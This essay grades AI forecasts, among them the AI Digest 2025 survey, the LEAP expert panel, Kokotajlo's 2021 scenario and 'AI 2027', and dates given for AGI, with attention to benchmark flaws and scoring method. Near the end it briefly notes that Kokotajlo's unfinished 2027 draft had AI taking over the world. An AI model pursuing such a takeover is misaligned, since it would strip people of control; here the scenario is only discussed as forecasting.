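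Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at less than 4%. The models that reached gold in 2025 all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. He had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and that the increase would be smaller if the AI could not solve the hardest problems.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

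From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran a survey asking for forecasts of where AI would stand on 31 December 2025. The survey had 421 respondents after filtering. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), it recruited them through Twitter, its mailing list and its own networks. Some well-known researchers shared their forecasts, which may have led their followers to take part.

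The respondents were therefore people who already followed AI closely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. It found that 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the published researchers in the previous section did, and three-quarters put the chance of it leading to extremely bad outcomes above 10%.

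| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
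| OpenAI rates a model at least medium risk for cybersecurity | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model high risk for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model high risk for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance | No ruling |
| OpenAI rates a model at least medium risk for autonomy | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
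| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

A RE-Bench score of 1 matches a strong human solution, so a model that does better scores above 1. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion risk in April 2025, so the forecasting question about that rating has no answer.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. In the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, and the combined median of 40% fell between the two. The RE-Bench forecast was also close, though the winning score covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

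**Cybench.** Epoch AI attributes the low forecast mainly to respondents who called the tasks hard without extrapolating from earlier scores, and to others who expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. The survey's starting figure, a record of 35%, was also out of date because AI Digest did not know that the American government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

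**OSWorld.** Because people do these tasks by looking at a screen, the cautious respondents thought a model would need multimodal skills, and language models were weak at those. But a model can do many of the tasks by typing commands, without interpreting the screen, so the result is weaker evidence of progress in vision than the test's name suggests. OSWorld also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after everyone had made their forecasts.

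**SWE-bench Verified** was the one benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents argued that companies were training their models to do well on it and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Many also started from o3's announced 71.7%. According to AI Digest, o3 had five attempts at each task, but the survey counted only single-attempt scores, the best of which was 62% in December 2024. Epoch AI found the overshoot slightly puzzling and thought it might be chance.

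**Risk ratings.** Respondents were right that models would probably reach medium risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. On weapons, many argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks this was correct, but these respondents overlooked how much a model could help a novice make a known threat. The verdict is less certain than the others because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest wrote that it would have to leave this question unresolved. The final scorecard nevertheless lists the answer as yes, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the old standard.

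**Revenue.** Part of this miss also came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

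**Public concern.** Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public within the year. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents simply chose a small round number. Concern rose, but only to 0.625%.

Roughly a third of respondents also gave optional 80% credible intervals. About 87% of the intervals for SWE-bench Verified contained the result, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. These respondents were fairly well calibrated on most benchmarks but overconfident about revenue.

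### Short timelines and accuracy

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than those who expected it later. On AI Digest's scoring scale, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, they averaged −0.014 across the five benchmarks, compared with 0.059 for people with later dates. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally accurate.

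A forecast date for HLMI also depends on more than expected benchmark scores. Someone might expect models to pass every test by 2027 but not expect HLMI until 2050, because they think the tests measure little of what workers do. The survey data could not disprove this view.

Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster behind Planned Obsolescence, came third among the 421 respondents despite the errors mentioned earlier. She submitted her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, and overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which was close to that figure. She then realised she had probably just multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure. A high rank in a contest shows that someone did better than the other participants, who may all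 have made the same mistake.

Her forecasts for the end of 2026 are already partly checkable:

- She expected $110 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so her median will probably be too low.
- She expected 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* puts that model at 167, so this forecast looks good.
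- She expected a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, but METR's present tasks cannot measure one that long.
- She was about 80% confident that AI still could not write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That looks doubtful if even a few of OpenAI's recent mathematical claims hold up.

She also expected AI to be able to organise a birthday party for about 20 children but not a wedding for 100 guests, and to make a coherent four-minute video but not a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry. These predictions would be more useful than another benchmark score, although she plans to rely on friends' judgement where she cannot test them. AI Digest also opened a new survey for 2026, which it can't grade until the year ends.

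### The LEAP panel

AI Digest's respondents volunteered through channels that attract people who expect rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to reach a wider range of experts with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. Each month the institute surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

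The institute found almost no sign that economists were more sceptical than industry staff. It compared pairs of expert groups in 408 cases and found a statistically significant difference in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Experts within every field disagreed widely. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of comparable forecasts.

The institute also seriously misinterpreted part of the panel's first results. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance, but it had asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality.

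A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. A panelist who is certain that 30% of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario and 70% will choose another would answer 30%, though she gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. The closest match may also be a poor one, so a panelist could choose the rapid scenario even if AI had written no such novel. Readers raised both problems in November 2025, and the institute corrected its wording to describe the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

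LEAP's forecasts of measurable quantities don't have this problem. Several of its forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compares some of them with results.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
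| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panelists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The figures in two of these rows may not be comparable. The FrontierMath score of 40% is for the original three tiers of difficulty, before Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026. The 94% came after the correction, so it is probably for a different version. Neither score is for the harder Tier 4, added in 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier in September 2026, using a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard.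 The 53% is evidence against the 23% forecast only if both refer to the same level.

The forecast of 4% for AI-assisted work is also odd, because LEAP's own baseline was that generative AI already assisted about 4.1% of American working hours in November 2024. If both figures measure the same thing, most panelists expected no growth in a year when companies were buying AI very quickly.

The longer-range forecasts look even more cautious. In 2025, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have solved more or less all of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

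### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Mostly, only company heads expected too much. He thinks a forecaster could have done well by assuming that whatever company heads said would take six months would take six to 18.

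He judged that two of his LEAP forecasts were far too low, with results outside his stated ranges, and that three were within range or on course to be. He also thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, though not by enough to fall outside his range.

His conclusion fits the questions he chose, but those questions overlap a good deal. FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problems are both about mathematics, while LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks are mostly about programming. Since a computer can often check answers in both subjects, a single improvement in reinforcement learning could make forecasts on all four too low, so they are closer to one or two surprises than to four.

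A different selection of forecasts gives a more mixed picture. AI Digest's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about AI, and most of the forecasts in Taylor's list for 2025 also expected too much. Todd does include one area where cautious forecasts were right. He and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, though predicting little economic change deserves little credit.

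The ranking of the groups is also less informative than it looks, because when results exceed nearly everyone's forecasts, the group with the highest forecasts looks best. The public expected less than the experts on most LEAP questions, so fast progress was bound to put the public near the bottom. Slow progress could reverse the order, as happened with the experts on climate technology in the 2022 tournament.

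His rule about company heads is harder to test because it allows up to three times the promised wait. It extends the deadline for Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of the code to September 2026. The later deadline fits Anthropic's own code fairly well, but at most other businesses AI's share of the code in January was so low that it would have had to more than double in eight months to reach 90%.

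### Growth on a logarithmic scale

Todd blames his low forecasts partly on doubt about whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal multiples, so the same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to 20%, rather than to the 12% one might expect.

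The difference soon becomes large. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. It reaches 16% after a year and a half and 64% after two and a half years. Someone who saw only the first rise, from 2% to 4%, and added two points every six months would predict 12% after two and a half years.

Doubling can't continue for long, because 64% would become 128%. A common way round this is to use odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by about 2.04, and the same multiple has different effects at different scores:

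| Starting score | Score after the same multiple of the odds |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% |

On this scale, FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 40% multiplied the odds by about 33, and its rise from 40% to 94% multiplied them by about 24. The second rise was larger in percentage points but somewhat smaller in odds, though it took less time. The comparison is rough because of the change in versions. A forecaster must still guess whether the odds will keep growing by the same multiple, and on SWE-bench Verified, scores rose more slowly than respondents expected.

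### When the benchmark is wrong

The highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified may have been lower than forecasters assumed. Epoch AI doubted this when it reviewed the survey, because earlier analyses had found only 5% to 10% of tasks to be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

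That is at least 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer could be sure of passing only the other 418, for a score of 83.6%. The 2025 result was just below that, at 80.9%. The median forecast of 88% would have required passing at least 22 faulty tasks.

Epoch AI found that 87% of the tasks, or about 435, had been solved by at least one model, so models must have passed about 17 of the tasks with faulty tests. Some of these solutions may have matched the tests by chance. But OpenAI's audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, and a model that has memorized the original repair may reproduce details that a faulty test requires. A score of 88% could therefore have reflected more memorization without any more skill. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

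The errors in FrontierMath were more widespread. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes corrections to errors in 42% of all its problems. Not every error would have changed a score, but in the extreme case, where models could get no credit for any of those problems, the highest possible score would have been 58%. The 40.7% score at the end of 2025 would then have meant solving about 70% of the sound problems.

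None of this changes who won the AI Digest survey, because respondents were predicting the best reported scores, not how well models could program or do mathematics. A respondent who predicted 88% for SWE-bench Verified was still wrong about the score, but that is poor evidence that she overestimated the models' programming ability. The nearly correct median forecast for FrontierMath is equally poor evidence that respondents knew how good models were at mathematics.

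Benchmark rules can also be unclear. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH, far above the 69.6% that Steinhardt had used two months earlier. The Metaculus question left unclear whether this result counted. Some people wanted to count it because programs are part of what an AI can use. Others replied that the competitions behind MATH ban calculators, and that a short script can try a thousand possible answers to a problem meant to test reasoning.

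## Scenarios and extended trend lines

A scenario is a story about the future that contains many linked claims, whereas forecasters usually answer a contest question with one number for one date. Scenario writers usually follow the path that seems most likely to them. In 2021 and 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, published well-known scenarios about AI. Enough of the dates in them have passed to grade a good part of both.

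### How a scenario differs from a single forecast

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, starting with 2022 and assuming each year had happened as he imagined it before writing the next. Uncertainty builds up quickly with this method. If a scenario contains ten claims, and each has a 90% chance of coming true given that the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten come true is only 35%. With forty claims, it is about 1.5%. Since a detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, graders count how many claims came true and check how far off the timing was.

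Kokotajlo acknowledged in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims. He thinks it is still worth writing, because an author who has to decide what happens next may find that an idea makes more or less sense than it seemed to. But the detail can mislead readers, because a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one even though each added detail lowers the chance that all of it comes true. Marcus wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the 2025 scenario had flourishes that reminded him of a thriller.

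The most likely path can also differ from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030. If she wrote a scenario about the most likely year, she would set the event in 2027 while giving it an 80% chance of happening later.

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Todd describes it as a modal forecast, meaning the most likely path rather than the median. One co-author, commenting on *My AI predictions for 2027*, said it was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he thought slower progress was about four times as likely as faster progress. Slower progress is therefore consistent with his forecast, but readers who saw only the title could easily have thought he expected 2027. The 2021 scenario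 is easier to judge by its dates, because Kokotajlo first posted it as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*.

### The 2021 scenario, claim by claim

Three published verdicts on the 2021 scenario are favourable. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, then listed exceptions. America restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as predicted, AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and a predicted wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

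The most systematic grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Its author judged 19 totally correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous and 7 totally incorrect. (The printed totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6, but the yearly rows add up to 9 and 7.) With half credit for the middle group, the score is 67%. It falls from 83% for 2022 to 70% for 2023 and 56% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

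The author also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already well known) to 5 (no trend behind it) and multiplied this by a correctness score of 0, 1 or 2. This method gives bold claims generous credit. A near miss on a claim of difficulty 5 earns 5 points, while a fully correct claim of difficulty 2 earns 4.

The table covers the scenario's main claims about multimodal models, chatbots and agents, including those for 2025 and 2026, which that grading left out.

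| Year | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have multimodal models about the size of GPT-3 | DeepMind's Flamingo was less than half that size; OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023 | Partly right |
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | Costs passed $100 million, according to Collier | Roughly right |
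| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | Graders disagree | Unclear |
| 2025 | Companies make models run longer, in teams, instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models and agent frameworks spread | Right |
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but erratic, and not much use for important work | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue covers training costs within about a year | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion | Right |
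| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Graders disagree, but revenue kept climbing | Mostly wrong |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Kokotajlo now says billions | Right, perhaps too low |
| 2026 | Chatbots commonly talk of pain, pleasure and an unjust system | Companies gave them different personalities, and no such shared story took hold | Mostly wrong |
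| 2024 | Agents do some impressive things but get distracted and are unreliable at most tasks | Agents were still too unreliable to catch on | Right |
| 2025 | A language model trained on games plays Diplomacy as well as experts | Cicero did so in 2022, with a caveat | Partly right |
| 2026 | Assistants finally do all the work people imagined for GPT-3 | Coding agents do a great deal; general assistants do much less | Partly right |
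| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | This did not become a common product | Wrong |

Of the 13 claims, six were right or roughly right, three were partly right, three were wrong or mostly wrong, and one was unclear. With the unclear claim left out and half credit for the partly right ones, the score is 63%, close to the 67% from the outside grading. A different choice of claims would change the score by several points.

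The graders disagree about whether companies stopped making models bigger in 2024. Collier told Kokotajlo that some bigger models had appeared that year, and Kokotajlo agreed, but whether the claim holds depends on what counts as "substantially" bigger. Kokotajlo made a good prediction that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The outside grader counted this among his most impressive predictions, at first citing a model trained with about a fourteenth as much. A reader pointed out that xAI had trained Grok-2 with about 3 × 10²⁵.

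They also disagree about the prediction that hype would fade. The outside grader thought it was one of the scenario's worst misses, while a reader thought it was "completely on the money". People did tire of some exaggerated claims in 2024, but Kokotajlo also wrote that chatbots had already captured most of their likely users, which was wrong.

Kokotajlo's forecast for agents came true, but companies didn't train them the way he expected. He thought companies would train language models on games, with Diplomacy as the breakthrough, and then apply the same methods to useful work. Instead, they trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research. By Kokotajlo's account, Cicero, the program that played Diplomacy, matched people only when they didn't know they were playing against a machine. He thinks his video-game forecast failed because having a model process a game's images in real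 time is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

The propaganda forecast did worse than any of these. Kokotajlo imagined that by 2026 AI would split the internet into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he considers the effect hard to measure. The outside grader's impression was that Kokotajlo's technical claims were generally more accurate than his claims about society.

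The outside grader also compared a language model's grades with human ones, a check missing from the automated gradings of forum posts and blog archives described earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted 29 predictions from the text, 23 of them valid. When it graded claims about 2022 and 2023, its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. A model with web search, which o3-mini lacked, might do better, but o3-mini also misdated one prediction to 2030 and still graded it confidently.

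### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as its AI takes over more and more of its own development. The story includes many numbers so that it could be checked later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked it using a pace multiplier, which is the progress made divided by the progress predicted over the same time. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

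AI 2027 predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 72% when the forecast was written, and it reached only 74.5%.

Pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

AI progressed on this benchmark at about a fifth of the predicted pace. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated its progress. The benchmark's faulty tests, described earlier, may have made both forecasts impossible to meet by skill alone.

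Combining all the numerical forecasts gave about 65% in February. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a preliminary figure of 75%, and the AI Futures Project's August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

AI progress may have caught up somewhat with the forecasts, but the August figure also covers a different set of them. The team dropped old forecasts, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, and the one for SWE-bench Verified had been among the worst misses. Dropping them is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is progressing now, but a forecaster's record should include expired misses. The three figures therefore don't show by themselves that AI sped up during 2026.

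The multiplier can also turn a date in the scenario into a revised forecast. The scenario starts in April 2025, or 2025.25, and the August update uses the start of 2027 for the arrival of an "automated coder". This is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. At 75% of the predicted pace, the calculation is:

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 ≈ 2027.6

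That is about the end of July 2027. At 65%, it would be December 2027, and at 90%, March 2027. These dates depend on progress continuing at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, although that pace rises steeply in 2027.

### Agents, revenue and an erroneous graph

The scenario's forecast for agents in mid-2025 was more modest than many company heads' promises. Companies would advertise personal assistants that could order a burrito but struggle to attract many users. Specialized agents would begin to change coding and research, but they would be expensive and sometimes bungle tasks in funny ways.

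Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this broadly accurate. OpenAI's advertisement for ChatGPT Agent showed it booking a trip, and the product did struggle to catch on. By September 2025, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. They found two small misses. The scenario had described people giving agents instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams, but few seemed to do so, and coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected.

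These grades seem fair, but some of the claims were easy. OpenAI had released Operator before the scenario came out, so such products already existed and were known to work badly. The scenario also acknowledges that its passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true at publication. The claim that coding agents would pull ahead of personal assistants was harder to get right, and it held up well.

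Their later predictions were less consistently accurate. The August update calls the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", "very on-point", but the one on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a top priority, but the AI Futures Project has seen no sign of that. The scenario also put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real gap between leading American companies at two months or less.

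Revenue grew faster than even this very fast scenario projected. It projected $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. According to Todd, the scenario projected $38 billion for September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also underestimated revenue, by a wider margin. Company valuations initially rose more slowly than the scenario projected, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

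Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the growth of METR's 80% time horizon with the growth they had predicted. Using a central path from their April 2025 model, they got 1.04, where 1 means exactly on pace. The same measurements give 0.66 against the graph they had shared with the public, which contained an error and showed a faster rise.

The 1.04 figure tests the model, but only on one path, chosen from those in which AI surpasses human coders in March 2027. The 0.66 figure tests the published curve, which is the forecast people saw. A forecaster's public record should use the published curve, because otherwise anyone could improve an old forecast by finding a mistake in it. Using the newer model in April 2025 would have led to a grade between the two.

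### Extending a doubling time

Many scenarios and forecasts depend on extending a trend line. Kwa and colleagues at METR plotted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to 2025 on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, which means that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. They extended the line to estimate when AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person a month.

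Anyone can reproduce the calculation roughly:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about one hour in February 2025.
2. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours.
3. Going from 1 hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings, because 2 multiplied by itself 7.4 times is about 167.
4. At seven months each, 7.4 doublings take about 52 months, which leads to June 2029.

If each doubling takes four months, as more recent estimates suggest, the same 7.4 doublings take about 30 months and end in August 2027. The two projections are fairly similar for the first few months but soon diverge.

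| Time from the start | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Horizon if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 months | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 18 months | 5.9 hours | 23 hours |
| 24 months | 10.8 hours | 64 hours |

After two years, the faster trend gives a horizon almost six times as long as the older trend does. A year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is above the values in both columns. The older trend was clearly too slow for that year, but a single strong model is not enough to establish a new trend.

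The line may also curve. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The month-long horizon then arrives after about 38 months instead of 52, and the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months, because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. An infinite horizon would mean that a task's length no longer affected whether AI could do it. The AI Futures Project's August update notes that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will curve, and that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need.

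Trends may also differ between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% horizon of "years to decades" at the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need little originality. METR's trend line could therefore be far too low for these tasks and too high for others, such as planning a product.

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project now gives most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the team extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates put the automated coder in May 2028.

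The starting value is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. With that starting value, the same calculation gives about 44 months, ending in spring 2030. The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. In surveys of Anthropic employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the 1.25 was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4 was a different kind of average from a later survey. Employees may also overestimate how much the tools help them. The team allowed for some of this by choosing a longer doubling time than the surveys imply.

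### Who does the grading, and what early accuracy proves

*AI 2027* graded its own predictions, and a finding that the scenario is roughly on track helps the project. The outside checks are also less independent than they look. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, Collier went through the 2021 scenario with Kokotajlo, who wrote it, and the outside grader changed several scores after showing a draft to Lifland, who had not checked all the scores carefully.

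Still, Lifland and Kokotajlo were not always lenient. They graded uplift in AI research at only 17% of the predicted pace, largely because they had changed their estimate of where it started. To use invented numbers, if they had estimated uplift at 1.3 in April 2025 and predicted 1.6 for a later date, then decided that it had really risen from 1.1 to 1.35, the gain would be 0.05 of the predicted 0.3 (17%) measured from the original estimate, but 0.25 (83%) measured from the corrected one. They described the same effect when the newsletter Second Thoughts cited the 17% as a serious failure. The low grade is legitimate, since they had overestimated uplift, but it exaggerates how slowly uplift grew.

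Second Thoughts had a better point about weighting. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up its own development, so this uplift matters far more to the scenario than the size of a data centre. An average that weights them equally can be high even if the central claim fails. The result also depends on how the forecasts are averaged. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 7 of the 15 numerical forecasts were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly averaged by category so that these would not dominate. This gave about 65%, lower than the 75% from averaging all 15 individually or the 84% from taking their median.

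The same problem affects gradings of other scenarios. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027: three are on track, one is clearly wrong, two are open and two are too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, counts as only one of eight, but the essay's argument about competition between countries depends partly on it.

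A reader of Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* tells two stories. In the first, which runs until early 2027, AI improves at a pace that many people would find believable. In the second, it suddenly takes over most office work. The reader argued that the first story coming true would not make the second any more likely. That claim is slightly too strong, because a forecaster who gets several years right has shown some understanding of the technology. But early success is only weak evidence for the second story if people who reject it expected much the same early events.

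Suppose someone gives the scenario's later part a 10% chance, and thinks the early claims had a 60% chance of going this well if the later part is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Seeing the early claims go this well should raise that person's estimate from 10% to about 14%. The 60% and 40% figures would have to be much further apart to make the person confident. When Collier asked how far Kokotajlo's record should change her mind, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

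Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has a similar gap, because he never published its most contested part. He later said that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world, and that many readers who thought AGI was decades away had found the published part plausible without noticing where it led. The scenario's good grades are for 2022 to 2026 and don't cover the takeover. Lifland and Kokotajlo also didn't expect the evidence from 2026 to settle whether AI would begin rapidly improving itself in 2027.

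## Dates given for AGI and the dispute over its arrival

Scenario writers describe a long series of events that ends in AGI, but most people who forecast AGI just give a date. Some of those dates passed decades ago, and others are only months away. Since September 2026, a few people in the industry have claimed that AGI is already here.

### Dates that have passed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, gives this forecast a deadline of 1985, which passed more than forty years ago without such machines. The forecast was unusually clear for its time and resembles the definition of HLMI in today's surveys, though Simon did not require machines to be better or cheaper than people.

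Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The forecast fails whether a generation is 30 years, as the Archive counts it, or 25. A better-known forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". This quotation is doubtful because Minsky later maintained that the magazine had misquoted him, which the Archive doesn't mention. Simon's forecast is safer evidence that the field's founders were overconfident.

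The Archive lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. It also includes some statements that were hardly forecasts. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg said that one of his company's goals for the next five to ten years was to surpass people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition. The Archive marks this as falsified, but missing a goal is different from making a wrong prediction.

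Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin expected his own company to have AGI by then. Both later changed their date to 2026.

### Dates that are still open

The table lists dates that had not passed in October 2026. Most come from *2025 in AI predictions*. Where someone gave only a waiting time, the date shown is the year of the remark plus that time.

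| Forecaster | Date | What should exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | End of 2026, "for sure" | AI smarter than any human at anything |
| Anthropic | Late 2026 or early 2027 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work through complex tasks for days or weeks |
| Dario Amodei | 2027 or 2028, "quite likely" | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks |
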